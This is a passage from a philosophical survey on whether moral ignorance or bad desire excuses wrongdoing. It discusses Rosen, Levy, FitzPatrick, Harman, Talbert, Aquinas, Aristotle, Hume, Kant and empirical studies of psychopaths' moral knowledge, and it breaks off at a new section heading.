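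These points are convincing about many familiar wrongs, but they do not affect the four steps. In the story, Ben sincerely believed his elders, so he did not secretly know better. He is blameless under the argument unless he once failed to examine that belief while knowing that he ought to.

Rosen accepts verdicts of this kind. He says that nobody in ancient Sumer objected to slavery on principle. A lord who bought and sold people might have reflected on right and wrong as carefully as anyone could ask, but it would have taken a moral genius to see that the practice was wrong. Rosen says much the same about an American father around 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is normal. The daughters may naturally resent him later, and it would be unseemly for him to do anything but apologise. But Rosen thinks the father has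 a good defence, because acting differently would have required him to invent a new sensibility.

Cora seems easier to blame than Ben, because she knows that killing is wrong. But Rosen tries to extend the argument to people like her. He imagines Bonnie, who elbows a parent with two small children into the gutter and takes their taxi. She knows that she has no right to it and doesn't care. Rosen suggests that someone who cares so little must be ignorant of how much other people's rights matter. He then supposes that a month earlier Bonnie caught a virus that removed her concern for others but left her reasoning intact. She has since gone through the philosophical arguments for morality and found them all unconvincing. She isn't to blame for catching the virus, and she hasn't reasoned carelessly, so Rosen concludes that she isn't to blame for taking the taxi. He suspects that the normal causes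 of bad character resemble the virus in every relevant way, though he admits that he has only asserted this.

If Rosen is right, Cora may be blameless too, but only because he counts a lack of concern as a kind of ignorance. Someone who thinks that Bonnie knows the act is wrong but wants the wrong things could accept that blame requires knowledge and still blame her.

### Levy's case for choice

Levy defends what he calls volitionism, the view that an agent is responsible only for what she has chosen, directly or indirectly. He argues against attributionism, which holds that she is responsible for whatever expresses her, including attitudes she never chose. Adams and T. M. Scanlon are both attributionists. Scanlon holds people responsible for attitudes that would respond to reasons in an ideally rational agent, so he thinks a man is responsible for his contempt for others but not for his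 height. Levy uses "responsible" to mean that reactions such as resentment would be justified, whether or not anyone may punish the agent, so the dispute isn't just about two senses of the word.

Levy thinks we should be able to call someone bad without blaming him. One of his examples is Phineas Gage, who was sober and hardworking until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, and then became dissolute and antisocial. According to Levy, Scanlon has to hold Gage responsible for his new character once the change is permanent and Gage does not reject it. Levy thinks Gage was disagreeable but not blameworthy. This is plausible, and it counts against Adams, who holds that thinking a person thoroughly selfish is already a form of unspoken blame. But Gage's injury also damaged his control over his impulses, so his case does not show that ignorance would excuse a healthy man like Ben.

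Levy argues that blame requires knowledge because people do not control what they don't know they are doing. A walker, for example, bends blades of grass at every step without controlling them. Suppose that plants can be harmed, that this is a moral reason not to tread on them, and that nobody knows it. Walkers would then cause a great deal of harm, but Levy says they would not be flouting any moral requirement, since people can flout only requirements they grasp. He thinks the same is true of someone who cannot grasp that another person's pain is a reason not to hurt them.

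Scanlon would reply that contempt is at least the kind of thing that reasons can change. Levy answers that control in principle does not make someone responsible if they lack actual control. If the steering wheel falls off his car, it does not help that cars are controllable in principle. Similarly, human beings would not become responsible for their height if they discovered that most other intelligent species could adjust theirs.

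Attributionists also point out that we ask people to justify their attitudes and expect them to apologise for some. Levy thinks a demand for justification is about the future. If someone shows a man that his opinions are racist and explains what is wrong with them, the man gains a chance to change and becomes responsible for what he does with it. It doesn't follow that he was responsible for his opinions before then. An apology may also be a way of denying responsibility, as when someone who treads on a stranger's foot in a crowded train says sorry to make clear that he did not mean to.

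### Whether the wrongdoer should have known better

FitzPatrick agrees that we may blame people for ignorant wrongdoing only if they are to blame for their ignorance. But he denies that to be to blame for their ignorance, they must have done something they knew was wrong. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946). FitzPatrick supposes that Potter sincerely regards his treatment of the town's poor families as aggressive but permissible business.

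According to FitzPatrick, whether Potter is to blame depends on what he could reasonably have been expected to do about his ignorance. Potter has had a good general education. He has lived for years in the same town as the Bailey family, who treat people much better, and he has dismissed their views without thinking about them. He takes his moral views from a narrow circle of rich men who profit from them, though he would never rely on a single group of analysts with a vested interest for information about the stock market. Since he has never noticed this inconsistency, he has not acted against his own judgment.

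FitzPatrick concludes that ignorance is blameworthy if the agent could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it, given his abilities and social opportunities, but failed to do so because of akrasia or because he culpably indulged a vice such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity. On this account, Potter is originally responsible for dismissing the Baileys' views, even though he didn't know that he was wrong to dismiss them. So step 1 is false, and we need not look for an earlier knowing sin.

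Some people avoid the truth on purpose so that they will have an excuse. Thomas Aquinas called this affected ignorance. FitzPatrick sets these people aside because they usually know that they are avoiding the truth, and Rosen could blame them too. FitzPatrick's argument concerns a Potter who is merely complacent.

Talbert (2013) reports in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame* that Levy replied to FitzPatrick in 2009 by arguing that Potter gives other people's views as much attention as he thinks they deserve. On Levy's account, Potter does not regard his arrogance as a vice, so nothing he believes or wants gives him a reason to restrain it. Potter could have done better only by chance or by acting irrationally, and Levy thinks it is unreasonable to expect that of anyone.

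Talbert agrees with Levy on this point and adds an objection. FitzPatrick allows that Aristotle may not be to blame for accepting slavery, because his society made its wrongness hard to see. But Potter's vices make the wrongness of his conduct hard for him to see, and Talbert asks why an obstacle inside a person should excuse less than one outside. FitzPatrick says that adults keep shaping their characters through their choices. Talbert replies that Potter's early choices were probably poor because he already had the beginnings of the same vices.

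If Levy is right, a man's excuse improves the more arrogant he becomes, because he sees less reason to listen to anyone. Levy can accept this, since he never denied that such a man is bad. FitzPatrick has a different difficulty, because he admits that there is no clear general rule for separating people who should have known better from people who could not have. He would excuse both victims of extreme indoctrination and reflective people who get a hard moral question wrong. Ben might belong in either group, or in neither, depending on what his clan allowed him to hear.

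Others keep a weaker knowledge requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Guerrero holds that someone who kills a creature, knowing that she doesn't know whether it has significant moral status, is blameworthy unless she believes that something of great moral importance compels her to kill it. Philip Robichaud argues that a driver can be to blame for an accident caused by faulty brake lights if she thought it would be good to check them, even if she never thought she was obliged to. Levy objects that when someone's reasons are good but not decisive, trivial influences determine what she does. Either proposal would allow much more blame than the regress argument does. But neither gives grounds for blaming Ben, who has no doubt that the guest's life counts for nothing against an insult to the family.

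### Whether moral ignorance excuses at all

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, thinks that FitzPatrick makes ethics look too easy by assuming that only people who have managed their beliefs badly could be wrong about a case like Potter's. She describes a businessman who is troubled when his brother calls his practices ruthless. He discusses them at length with his brother and others, and concludes that the economy does best when companies maximise profits and that progress always has casualties. Another example is a man raised in a Mafia family to believe that he owes everything to the family business and nothing to outsiders. He kills a shop owner who won't pay for protection. Harman stipulates that both men have thought about morality as responsibly as anyone could require. FitzPatrick's condition would excuse them, but Harman thinks they are plainly to blame.

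She therefore rejects step 1 for moral ignorance. Step 1 rests on cases like Ada's, and Harman argues that such cases support only part of it. In her own version, Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, blamelessly believing that it is sugar. Anne doesn't know that her act is wrong, but she also doesn't know the facts that make it wrong, so her innocence may show only that blameless ignorance of the facts is an excuse. An ancient slaveholder lacks that excuse because he knows that he is enslaving people. To excuse him, Rosen needs the further claim that ignorance of the wrongness is enough, and Anne's case gives no reason to believe it.

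Even factual ignorance doesn't always excuse. Harman imagines Alice, who thinks a powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. Alice doesn't know that she is poisoning Bob, but she knows that she may be, which is enough to make her blameworthy. Anne has no such suspicion, and Harman holds that she is blameless because nothing she knows or suspects could be a basis for blaming her.

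This is why many philosophers, including Arpaly, think that ignorance of fact can excuse someone like Ada while moral ignorance like Ben's does not.

Harman suggests that people are morally obliged to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions. Those who don't believe them are often to blame, no matter how carefully they have thought, because the failure can involve caring too little about what matters morally. In her view, one way to care about a person's pain is to believe that an act is wrong because it would hurt them. So, like Adams, she blames people for some of their beliefs. She makes an exception for moral mistakes that follow from blameless factual ones.

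Harman thinks that the Mafia killer's moral beliefs are unjustified, but she is willing to blame him even if his evidence supports them. In that case, she would call it bad luck that his circumstances made him, in some respects, a bad person. She acknowledges that she has not argued for her view independently of the judgment that such people are blameworthy, so readers inclined to excuse the killer will find little reason to change their minds.

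Talbert gives more of an argument, addressing the charge that it is unfair to blame people like Potter. In the film, Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping that George will be prosecuted and his business will fail. Talbert grants that Potter may be unable to see anything wrong with this. But he argues that George can still justify his resentment by pointing to what Potter knew and wanted. Potter deliberately injured George for gain, and so treated his welfare as unimportant.

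Levy would say that the resentment is unfair, because Potter could not rationally have done otherwise. Talbert replies that people usually excuse unavoidable acts, such as compulsive ones, because those acts do not express the person's own judgments. But Potter is in full control of himself, does exactly what he likes, and would have acted differently if he had seen a reason to. When George says that Potter ought not to have kept the money, he may simply mean that he himself deserves better. He need not mean it as advice that Potter was in a position to take.

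Talbert also thinks Levy's plant example fails. The walkers are innocent because they don't know that they harm plants by treading on them, which is ignorance of fact. To be ignorant in the way Potter is, they would have to know that the plants were in pain and believe it did not matter. Talbert says he would then be open to resentment if he trod on one without justification. This seems right, and it leaves Levy without a clear case in which purely moral ignorance excuses.

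We can infer less about someone's attitudes when she doesn't know the relevant facts. Talbert thinks, for example, that some parents who forgot their small children in hot cars cared about them as much as morality requires. We can usually infer much more about a man who knows his action will hurt someone, but a good deal still depends on his reasons. Talbert says that people blame the Confederate general Robert E. Lee less if they think he fought out of loyalty to Virginia than if they think he fought out of racial hatred, although he was morally mistaken in either case.

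Talbert shows that George can resent Potter without being wrong about him. Levy can still object that resentment is a burden, and that it is unfair to impose it on a man who had no real chance to avoid it. Whether Talbert has answered this objection depends on whether blame is more like a sanction, which people should have a fair opportunity to avoid, or more like a judgment, which only needs to be accurate.

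### Harman's puzzle about failing to realize something

*When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (Harman 2017) raises a difficulty for Harman's own side with three cases. Sam keeps slaves and thinks it is permissible. Harry repeatedly makes sexual advances to a subordinate, Tess, who rebuffs him every time. He does not realize that this is sexual harassment or that it is wrong. Emily is an engineer trying to rescue ten people from a partly collapsed building. She knows the position of every wall and person, and the relevant laws of physics. She could work out from this how to save all ten, but the reasoning is difficult and the oxygen is running out. She carries out the best plan she has found, which saves nine.

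Harman thinks it is wrong to let the tenth person die, since the death was unnecessary, but she considers Emily clearly blameless and Sam and Harry blameworthy. Sam knows that his conduct has a certain feature, and that feature makes it wrong. This cannot explain why he is blameworthy and Emily is not, because the same is true of her. She knows that she is removing this wall, with the people and rubble in these positions and under these physical laws, and those facts together guarantee that someone will die needlessly.

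One could say that Emily's act is wrong because of the needless death, not because of the positions of the walls. But then Harry may escape blame too. His conduct would be wrong because it is sexual harassment, which he doesn't know, and not because he keeps making unwelcome advances, which he does know.

Harman also considers an explanation in terms of caring, on which Sam and Harry don't care enough to avoid what they know they are doing, whereas Emily doesn't fully understand what the facts she knows imply. But Harry doesn't see what the facts he knows imply either, and Harman finds no account of understanding that separates him from Emily. She stands by her three verdicts and leaves the puzzle unsolved.

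Perhaps Emily and Harry differ in the kind of thing they missed. Emily missed a fact about what would happen to somebody, and she would have changed her plan at once if a colleague had pointed it out. Harry already knows that Tess keeps refusing him, and he may have missed only how much that matters. This would fit the distinction between factual and moral ignorance. But real cases often involve both. If Harry had no idea that he was distressing Tess, his ignorance would be partly factual, and it would be less clear how much to blame him.

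### The capacity to recognise and act on reasons

The regress argument makes blame depend on what the agent actually knew at some point, while other views make it depend on what she was able to understand. Susan Wolf argues for one of these views in "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987), using the example of a dictator named JoJo. His sadistic father, also a dictator, keeps him at his side as a child, and JoJo grows up to admire him and share his values. Because JoJo fully approves of his desires, real self views seem to imply that he is fully responsible.

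Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She adds a condition she calls sanity, which includes the ability to recognise and appreciate the difference between right and wrong. JoJo may reason well about how to run a prison and still lack this ability. On her view, someone who has the ability but fails to use it can be blameworthy for an act he thinks is permissible. Ben could be such a person. If a patient friend could have persuaded him that his elders were wrong, he had the ability that JoJo lacks.

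Wolf's condition does not start another regress, because a person can be responsible for how she uses an ability without being responsible for having it. This applies to normative competence, the ability to understand and apply moral standards, which Levy points out usually depends on luck in upbringing and natural endowment.

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace divides the relevant capacity into the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour in the light of them. He thinks it is unfair to hold people to moral demands if they lack these powers. They are general powers, which a person can have without exercising them on a particular occasion. A competent adult who loses her temper still has them, just as a fluent speaker who makes a grammatical mistake still knows the language. Kleptomaniacs and addicts may understand why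 they should stop. If they cannot act on that understanding, they lack the second power, and Wallace can excuse them without saying that their desires are weak or not really theirs.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), look at the process that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge, and ask how it would respond if the agent's reasons were different. They require the process to be moderately responsive to reasons, which has two parts. The agent must be receptive, meaning that she would recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern across a range of situations, and some of these must be moral reasons. The process must also be reactive, but only weakly: there must be at least one possible situation in which it would lead her to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. (They also require the process to be the agent's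 own, which depends on its history.)

Suppose that Cora would have put the poison away if a police officer had sat down at the table. Her deliberation is then reactive, even though no thought of the guest's suffering would have stopped her. She also understands moral reasons, so she meets both parts of the requirement and may be to blame. JoJo would also put his instruments away for a strong enough reason, perhaps an approaching army, but he fails the test of receptivity if he cannot recognise moral reasons. The test of reactivity may be too easy to pass. A kleptomaniac who would stop stealing only if the shop caught fire would pass it, but this hardly shows that she could have resisted an ordinary urge to steal.

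Some capacity views are designed for people who forget or fail to notice something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Frank, whose house burns down because he forgot to turn off the stove. He had never forgotten before, and it had never occurred to him to be more careful, so the blame can't be traced to an earlier failing. Many people still think he is blameworthy. Randolph Clarke, Fernando Rudy-Hiller and George Sher explain this by saying that a person can be directly to blame for something he was unaware of. On a typical version, he should have been aware of it, and he had the capacity to be and a fair opportunity to use that capacity.

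This would explain why people might blame the pilot who misses the gust lock although she cares deeply about her passengers. The desire view excuses her, and so does the regress argument, unless she knowingly skipped a precaution. If she is blameworthy, blame sometimes depends on neither what a person wanted nor what she knew. But the explanation needs an account of what "she could have noticed the lock" means. Having noticed it on a thousand other flights shows that she has the general ability, but not that she could have used it that morning, when nothing prompted her to think of the lock.

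### What ordinary judgments can settle

Many of these arguments appeal to what people would ordinarily say about a case, and psychologists can test such claims. In "Crime and Punishment" (2008), Fiery Cushman gave people short stories about an actor who might harm someone. He separately varied whether the actor believed harm would follow, whether the actor wanted it to, and whether it did. People judged how wrong or permissible the act was, or how much blame or punishment the actor deserved.

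In most real crimes the belief and the desire go together, so it is hard to tell which one people are responding to. Two versions of the tea story separate them. In one, Cora expects the guest to die but wants only his house, and in the other, Ada wants the guest dead but believes the powder is sugar. Cushman found that both belief and desire influenced people's judgments, but that believing harm would follow mattered more than wanting it. Whether the harm occurred influenced blame and punishment more than judgments of wrongness.

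The desire view predicts much of the greater weight of belief, though that weight may look like evidence that blame tracks cognition. Arpaly and Schroeder would blame the Cora who wants the house for her indifference, and would not blame Ada for a wish that played no part in what she did. The belief that Cushman varied was a factual one about whether harm would follow, so his results do not show whether people would excuse Ben, who had no false belief about the harm.

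More direct evidence about moral ignorance comes from Faraci and Shoemaker's students, who blamed the isolated JoJo less but did not excuse him. This gives some support to FitzPatrick's view that a person's opportunities to learn better matter, and it fits poorly with the idea that blameless moral ignorance is a complete excuse. But the students may have assumed that even an isolated JoJo could have worked out that torture is wrong.

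Survey results of this kind can show that a philosopher is mistaken about what most people think, but not that most people are right. Cushman's participants let the outcome affect how much they blamed someone, although luck alone can lead to different outcomes for two people with the same beliefs and desires. Rosen knows that his conclusion conflicts with common opinion, but he argues that common opinion conflicts with a principle people already accept when they excuse someone like Ada. To answer him, one has to show that people accept the principle only for ignorance of fact, or give a reason to limit it to such ignorance.

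## Whether wanting the wrong thing is a failure of reason

So far, both sides of the dispute have treated Ben's false moral belief and Cora's murderous desire as different kinds of fault. Some philosophers think a bad desire is itself a mistake of reason. If they are right, Cora has a cognitive defect too, and there may be no separate fault of desire for blame to depend on.

### Whether anyone does wrong knowingly

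Socrates held an extreme version of this view. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he discusses people who say they knew what was best but were overcome by pleasure. His companions agree that the pleasant is good and the painful is bad. On that assumption, someone who gives in to a pleasure and suffers for it later has taken a smaller good when he could have had a larger one. Socrates thinks nobody would do this if he had measured the two correctly. He concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance, and that no one willingly pursues what he believes to be bad. He explains cowardice the same way, arguing that cowards refuse to go to war because they are wrong about what they should dread.

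The argument is about what is good or bad for the person choosing. Cora can admit that death is bad for the guest and still expect to enjoy living in his house. To show that she is mistaken, Socrates would also have to show that murder is bad for the murderer. He comes close to assuming this, since he gets his companions to agree that honourable actions are always good and pleasant for the person who does them, but Cora need not accept that claim.

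In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view contradicts the observed facts. A man who gives in to temptation did not think, before the temptation came, that he ought to give in. Aristotle calls such a man akratic, often translated as "incontinent". A self-indulgent man may eat the same large dinner, but unlike the akratic man he eats it by choice, because he thinks he ought always to pursue the pleasure in front of him.

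Aristotle still has to explain how the incontinent man can act against what he knows. He points out that a person who is asleep, mad or drunk can have knowledge without using it. A drunk may recite the verses of Empedocles without taking them in, and a man gripped by appetite may say that he ought to stop without taking that in either. He knows a general rule against tasting certain things. But he also believes that sweet things are pleasant and that the thing in front of him is sweet, and his appetite makes him act on those beliefs instead of the rule. Aristotle ends up closer to Socrates than he began, because on this account the man does not fully grasp the particular case when he acts.

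Aristotle calls the incontinent man "half-wicked" because his purpose is good. He compares him to a city that has good laws but does not use them, and the wicked man to a city that uses its laws but has bad ones. Aristotle also thinks worse of someone who goes to excess with a slight appetite than of someone who does so with a strong one, because he wonders what the first man would do if he were strongly tempted. Arpaly's measure of indifference, on which failing an easy test shows less concern than failing a hard one, gives the same ranking.

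According to *Practical Ignorance in Moral Actions*, Aristotle seems to side with Socrates elsewhere in the *Ethics*, where he writes that every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do. But he thinks we blame people for this ignorance of how one ought to live, and pardon people who are ignorant of the particulars of what they are doing, as Ada was. Harman draws much the same line between moral and factual ignorance.

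Cora knows that killing the guest is wrong and prefers to do it. She fits neither of Aristotle's types. She isn't incontinent, because she feels no conflict, and she isn't quite like the self-indulgent man, because she doesn't believe that she ought to kill the guest.

### Aquinas on ignorance, passion and malice

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought human action had three sources: the intellect, the bodily appetites that give rise to passions, and the will, which he understood as an appetite guided by reason. In his view, a defect in the intellect can lead to sins of ignorance, a defect in the bodily appetites to sins of passion, and a defect in the will to sins of malice.

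Aquinas does not count every ignorant wrongdoer as sinning from ignorance. In *Of the Causes of Sin, in Particular*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he describes a man who kills his father without recognising him. If the man would have held back had he known, his ignorance caused the killing. But if he would gladly have killed his father anyway, he acts in ignorance but not because of it, and Aquinas does not excuse him. On this view, ignorance would also not excuse an Ada who wants her guest dead, thinks the powder is sugar, and would have used cyanide if she had had any. Arpaly and Schroeder would not blame her for a wish that played no part in the poisoning. They seem closer to the truth about the act, although Aquinas is right that we learn nothing good about her from her ignorance.

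Aquinas also thinks that everyone has a duty to know the universal principles of right. Ben's ignorance of them is therefore a sin if he could have overcome it with more effort, and an excuse if he could not.

Passion works less directly. In *Of the Cause of Sin, on the Part of the Sensitive Appetite*, Aquinas says that a strong passion can distract a person from what he knows, incline him against it, or affect his body so much that he cannot reason properly. Following Aristotle, he describes a man who accepts both that fornication is never lawful and that pleasure should be pursued. Lust stops him from reasoning from the first principle, so he reasons from the second. When the lust passes, he can see his mistake.

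Malice involves no such interruption. In *Malice as a Cause of Sin*, Aquinas says that a will is disordered when it loves a lesser good more than a greater one. He compares this with the healthy choice of someone who knowingly gives up a limb to save his life. The malicious person makes the same kind of trade with the wrong priorities, knowingly accepting a spiritual loss to get money or pleasure. This describes the Cora who wants the house. She would be happy to have it without killing anyone, just as Aquinas's lustful man would rather have his pleasure without offending God, but if she has to choose, she prefers murder to going without the house.

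A person can come to sin from malice through habit, through what Aquinas calls a diseased condition of the body, or because something that held him back is gone. Someone who avoids sin only because he fears hell will sin from malice as soon as he stops being afraid, because he never disliked the sin itself.

Aquinas gives three reasons why sinning from malice is worse than sinning from passion. First, a malicious sin belongs more fully to the will, which moves towards the bad on its own rather than being pushed from outside by a passion. Second, malice that comes from habit lasts, like a chronic disease, whereas an angry man soon repents. Third, a man who sins from passion still has good ends and loses sight of them temporarily, while the malicious man's ends are themselves bad.

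Aquinas himself raises an objection to the third reason. If being wrong about what to live for is the greatest ignorance, and ignorance excuses, then malice should be the most excusable sin. He replies that this sort of ignorance neither excuses a sin nor lessens it. Elsewhere he explains that every bad person's ignorance results from the passion or habit that causes the sin, and does not itself cause the sin. On this account, Cora wrongly thinks the house is worth a murder because she loves it too much, and telling her about her error would not remove its cause.

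### Whether people want the bad as bad

Aquinas took the idea that every action aims at some good from the opening of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He therefore denied that anyone can intend something bad as such, and thought Socrates "somewhat right", because the will never turns to evil unless it looks good in some respect. This principle, known as the guise of the good, appears to conflict with Arpaly and Schroeder's notion of ill will as an intrinsic desire for something bad.

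Cruelty is the obvious counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) mentions it as an objection to the related theory that evil is only a lack of goodness. A sadistic torturer lacks compassion, but she also wants her victims to suffer. McCluskey's *Thomas Aquinas on Moral Wrongdoing* discusses what Peter Kivy calls unmotivated malice, which serves neither the agent's interests nor anyone else's. Aquinas could reply that the torturer wants pleasure, which is a good. But she takes pleasure in her victims' suffering because she wants them to suffer, so this reply may get the explanation backwards.

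Hume offers another counterexample when he remarks that people naturally desire what is forbidden and enjoy some acts merely because they are unlawful. In *Hume and the Guise of the Bad*, Orsi explains how this could happen to someone who wants a juicy fruit from a neighbour's tree but feels uneasy because she believes stealing is wrong. If neither feeling easily overcomes the other, the conflict between them can produce a new desire for the fruit as something forbidden, which strengthens her original appetite. Orsi stresses that there would be no conflict if the person didn't take her moral judgment seriously. The new desire therefore depends on a correct belief about right and wrong.

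A defender of the guise of the good can say that the thief sees something attractive in defiance. That is probably true, but it makes the principle much weaker. If "good" means only "attractive in some respect", then Cora may be right that living in the house would be pleasant or that revenge would be satisfying, and she would have no false belief about either. To show that she is mistaken, the defender has to say that she ranks these things wrongly, and it is not obvious that ranking one thing above another is a belief.

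### Hume and Kant on bad ends

Hume thought that wanting the wrong thing is not a failure of reason. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, he argues that only something that represents the world can agree or disagree with truth and reason, and that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world. He says that being angry no more refers to anything else than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. People can call a passion unreasonable only if it involves a mistaken judgment about its object or about the means, and even then it is the judgment that is unreasonable. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

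Cora makes neither mistake, since the guest exists and the cyanide works. So according to Hume, her desire is not contrary to reason, although he would still call her vicious, because he thinks people judge character by sentiment. He thinks people believe reason can condemn a desire because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Writers on artificial intelligence rely on a similar separation of reason from desire when they argue that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.

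The comparison with height fails as it stands because Cora's hatred is directed at the guest, while height isn't directed at anything. But Hume's conclusion can still hold without it. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a shopping list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what the man bought, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Many philosophers think beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopping list, so a desire can be about the world without being false when the world doesn't match it.

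Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, argues that Hume meant what he said about the scratched finger and that the result is hard to accept. On Hume's account, it is not irrational for a man to make counting blades of grass his only aim in life, or to spend his evenings howling at the moon. In his last years, the American millionaire Howard Hughes lay drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and accumulating money. If he did this efficiently, Hume would have to count him as rational. These examples suggest that people can criticise ends as irrational, but the ends in them are pointless or ruinous for the person who has them, and Cora's is neither.

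Followers of Immanuel Kant think that immoral ends are irrational too. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant holds that people act on principles and that reason requires them to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. He describes a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the man's plan would fail, so he needs other people to keep a rule he exempts himself from.

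Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, makes an argument that applies more directly to Cora. Cora treats having set herself a goal as a reason to pursue it. But the guest sets goals too, and one of them is to go on living. If her goals matter because she is able to set goals, his must matter too, and she contradicts herself by killing him. Cora might answer that her goals give reasons only to her and his only to him. Korsgaard denies that reasons can be private in this way, but many philosophers think this is the weakest step in her argument.

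Bernard Williams rejected the view that wanting the wrong thing is in itself a failure of reason. He imagined a man who treats his wife badly and is unmoved when others tell him to stop. Williams would call him selfish and brutal, among other things. But if nothing the man cares about could lead him by sound reasoning to treat her better, Williams saw no ground for saying that he has a reason to do so and is failing to see it.

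Even if the Kantians are right, they have not shown that Cora is ignorant of anything. In *Religion Within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant says that even a wicked person recognises the moral law but puts self-love before it. This is close to Aquinas's account of malice. Kant considers putting self-love first a failure of reason because practical reason includes the power to govern one's choices, and Cora misuses that power. Giving her information would not correct this failure, so it is unlike Ada's and does not provide the same excuse.

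### Desires as evaluations

T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith hold a more modest view, on which most desires and emotions embody judgments about what matters. Smith (2008), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, calls her version the rational relations view. On this view, a person is answerable for whatever reflects her judgment. Most desires, fears and resentments do, because they normally change when she changes her mind about her reasons. Even what she notices can reflect her judgment, because it reflects what she considers important. Cora is therefore answerable for her hatred, whether or not she ever chose to hate the guest, because it embodies the judgment that his life is not worth protecting.

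Susan Wolf had objected that theories of this type allow only a superficial kind of blame. We can call an earthquake or a defective tyre bad without holding it responsible, and she thought that blaming a person merely because an attitude expresses their nature goes no deeper. Smith agrees that some assessments are superficial. When she failed a hearing test as a child, she fell below a standard, but nobody could properly reproach her for it. She argues that criticism of someone's contempt is different because it includes a demand that the person justify the contempt or admit fault, and nobody can address such a demand to a tyre or to a child's hearing.

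If desires embody evaluations in this way, a fault of desire differs less sharply from a fault of cognition. Cora's desire goes with a judgment about how much the guest matters, and Ben's false belief is a judgment about the same thing. But this similarity does not settle whether they are to blame. Rosen also treated a lack of concern as a mistake about what matters, and he concluded that Bonnie, whose virus removed her concern for others, was not to blame for stealing the taxi. Smith draws the opposite conclusion from a similar premise, because she thinks people have to answer for their mistaken evaluations.

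Desires that conflict with a person's judgment are harder for the view to explain. A passenger may be terrified of flying although she is convinced it is safe, and Huck is reluctant to betray Jim although he sincerely believes he ought to. Smith claims only that attitudes generally reflect judgments, so she can treat the passenger as an exception. But Arpaly wants to praise Huck's reluctance. It seems fair to say that this reluctance embodies a judgment he has never put into words, perhaps that Jim matters as much as anyone. But a judgment that Huck would deny, and that shows only in what he is willing to do, is very like what Arpaly calls concern.

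### What psychopaths know

If someone could understand morality fully and not care about it, wanting the wrong thing would not have to involve ignorance. People often describe psychopaths this way. Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor scores a person on 20 items, including lack of remorse, callousness and impulsiveness, for a total of up to 40. Many researchers treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy.

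The psychologist James Blair tested psychopaths' moral understanding in 1995 with a task that developmental psychologists had designed for children. Participants judge moral wrongs, such as hitting another child, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, think that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it but that hitting would still be wrong. Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not draw this distinction, and they were less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

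Blair had predicted that the participants would treat moral wrongs as mere breaches of convention, but they made the opposite mistake and said that breaches of convention would be wrong even if the rules allowed them. He suggested that they were trying to show that they had learned the rules, which would be sensible in a secure hospital. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they understood. The study was also very small.

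Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the task to deal with this problem. They told 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts people would consider wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out those acts, so a prisoner could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but some components of the score did, as did intelligence. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

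Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser had gone further in 2010, in a paper called *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave moral dilemmas, such as whether one may kill one person to save several others, to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. The three groups gave similar answers. However, a comparison between groups of 14 and 35 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The dilemmas also measured what people judged, not how much they cared, so the claim that psychopaths don't care rests on other evidence.

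A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found that people with higher psychopathy scores gave somewhat different answers to moral dilemmas (a correlation of about 0.16) and did slightly worse on tests of moral reasoning (about 0.10). Psychopathy scores therefore account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers to the dilemmas. With 109 prisoners, Aharoni and colleagues could easily have missed a relationship that weak, so their result is consistent with the meta-analysis.

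These studies make it hard to maintain that psychopaths are simply ignorant of right and wrong, but they don't show that psychopaths' moral knowledge is intact. A weak correlation across all levels of psychopathy could hide a serious deficit in the few people with the highest scores. And the prisoners in Aharoni's study could have done well by knowing which acts other people condemn, without sharing their disapproval. Aristotle's drunk knows the verses of Empedocles in a similarly shallow way. The tests can't establish whether a psychopath understands why another person's pain is a reason not to hurt them. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could fully understand this without caring, in which case no test of knowledge alone could settle the matter.

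### Whether psychopaths are to blame

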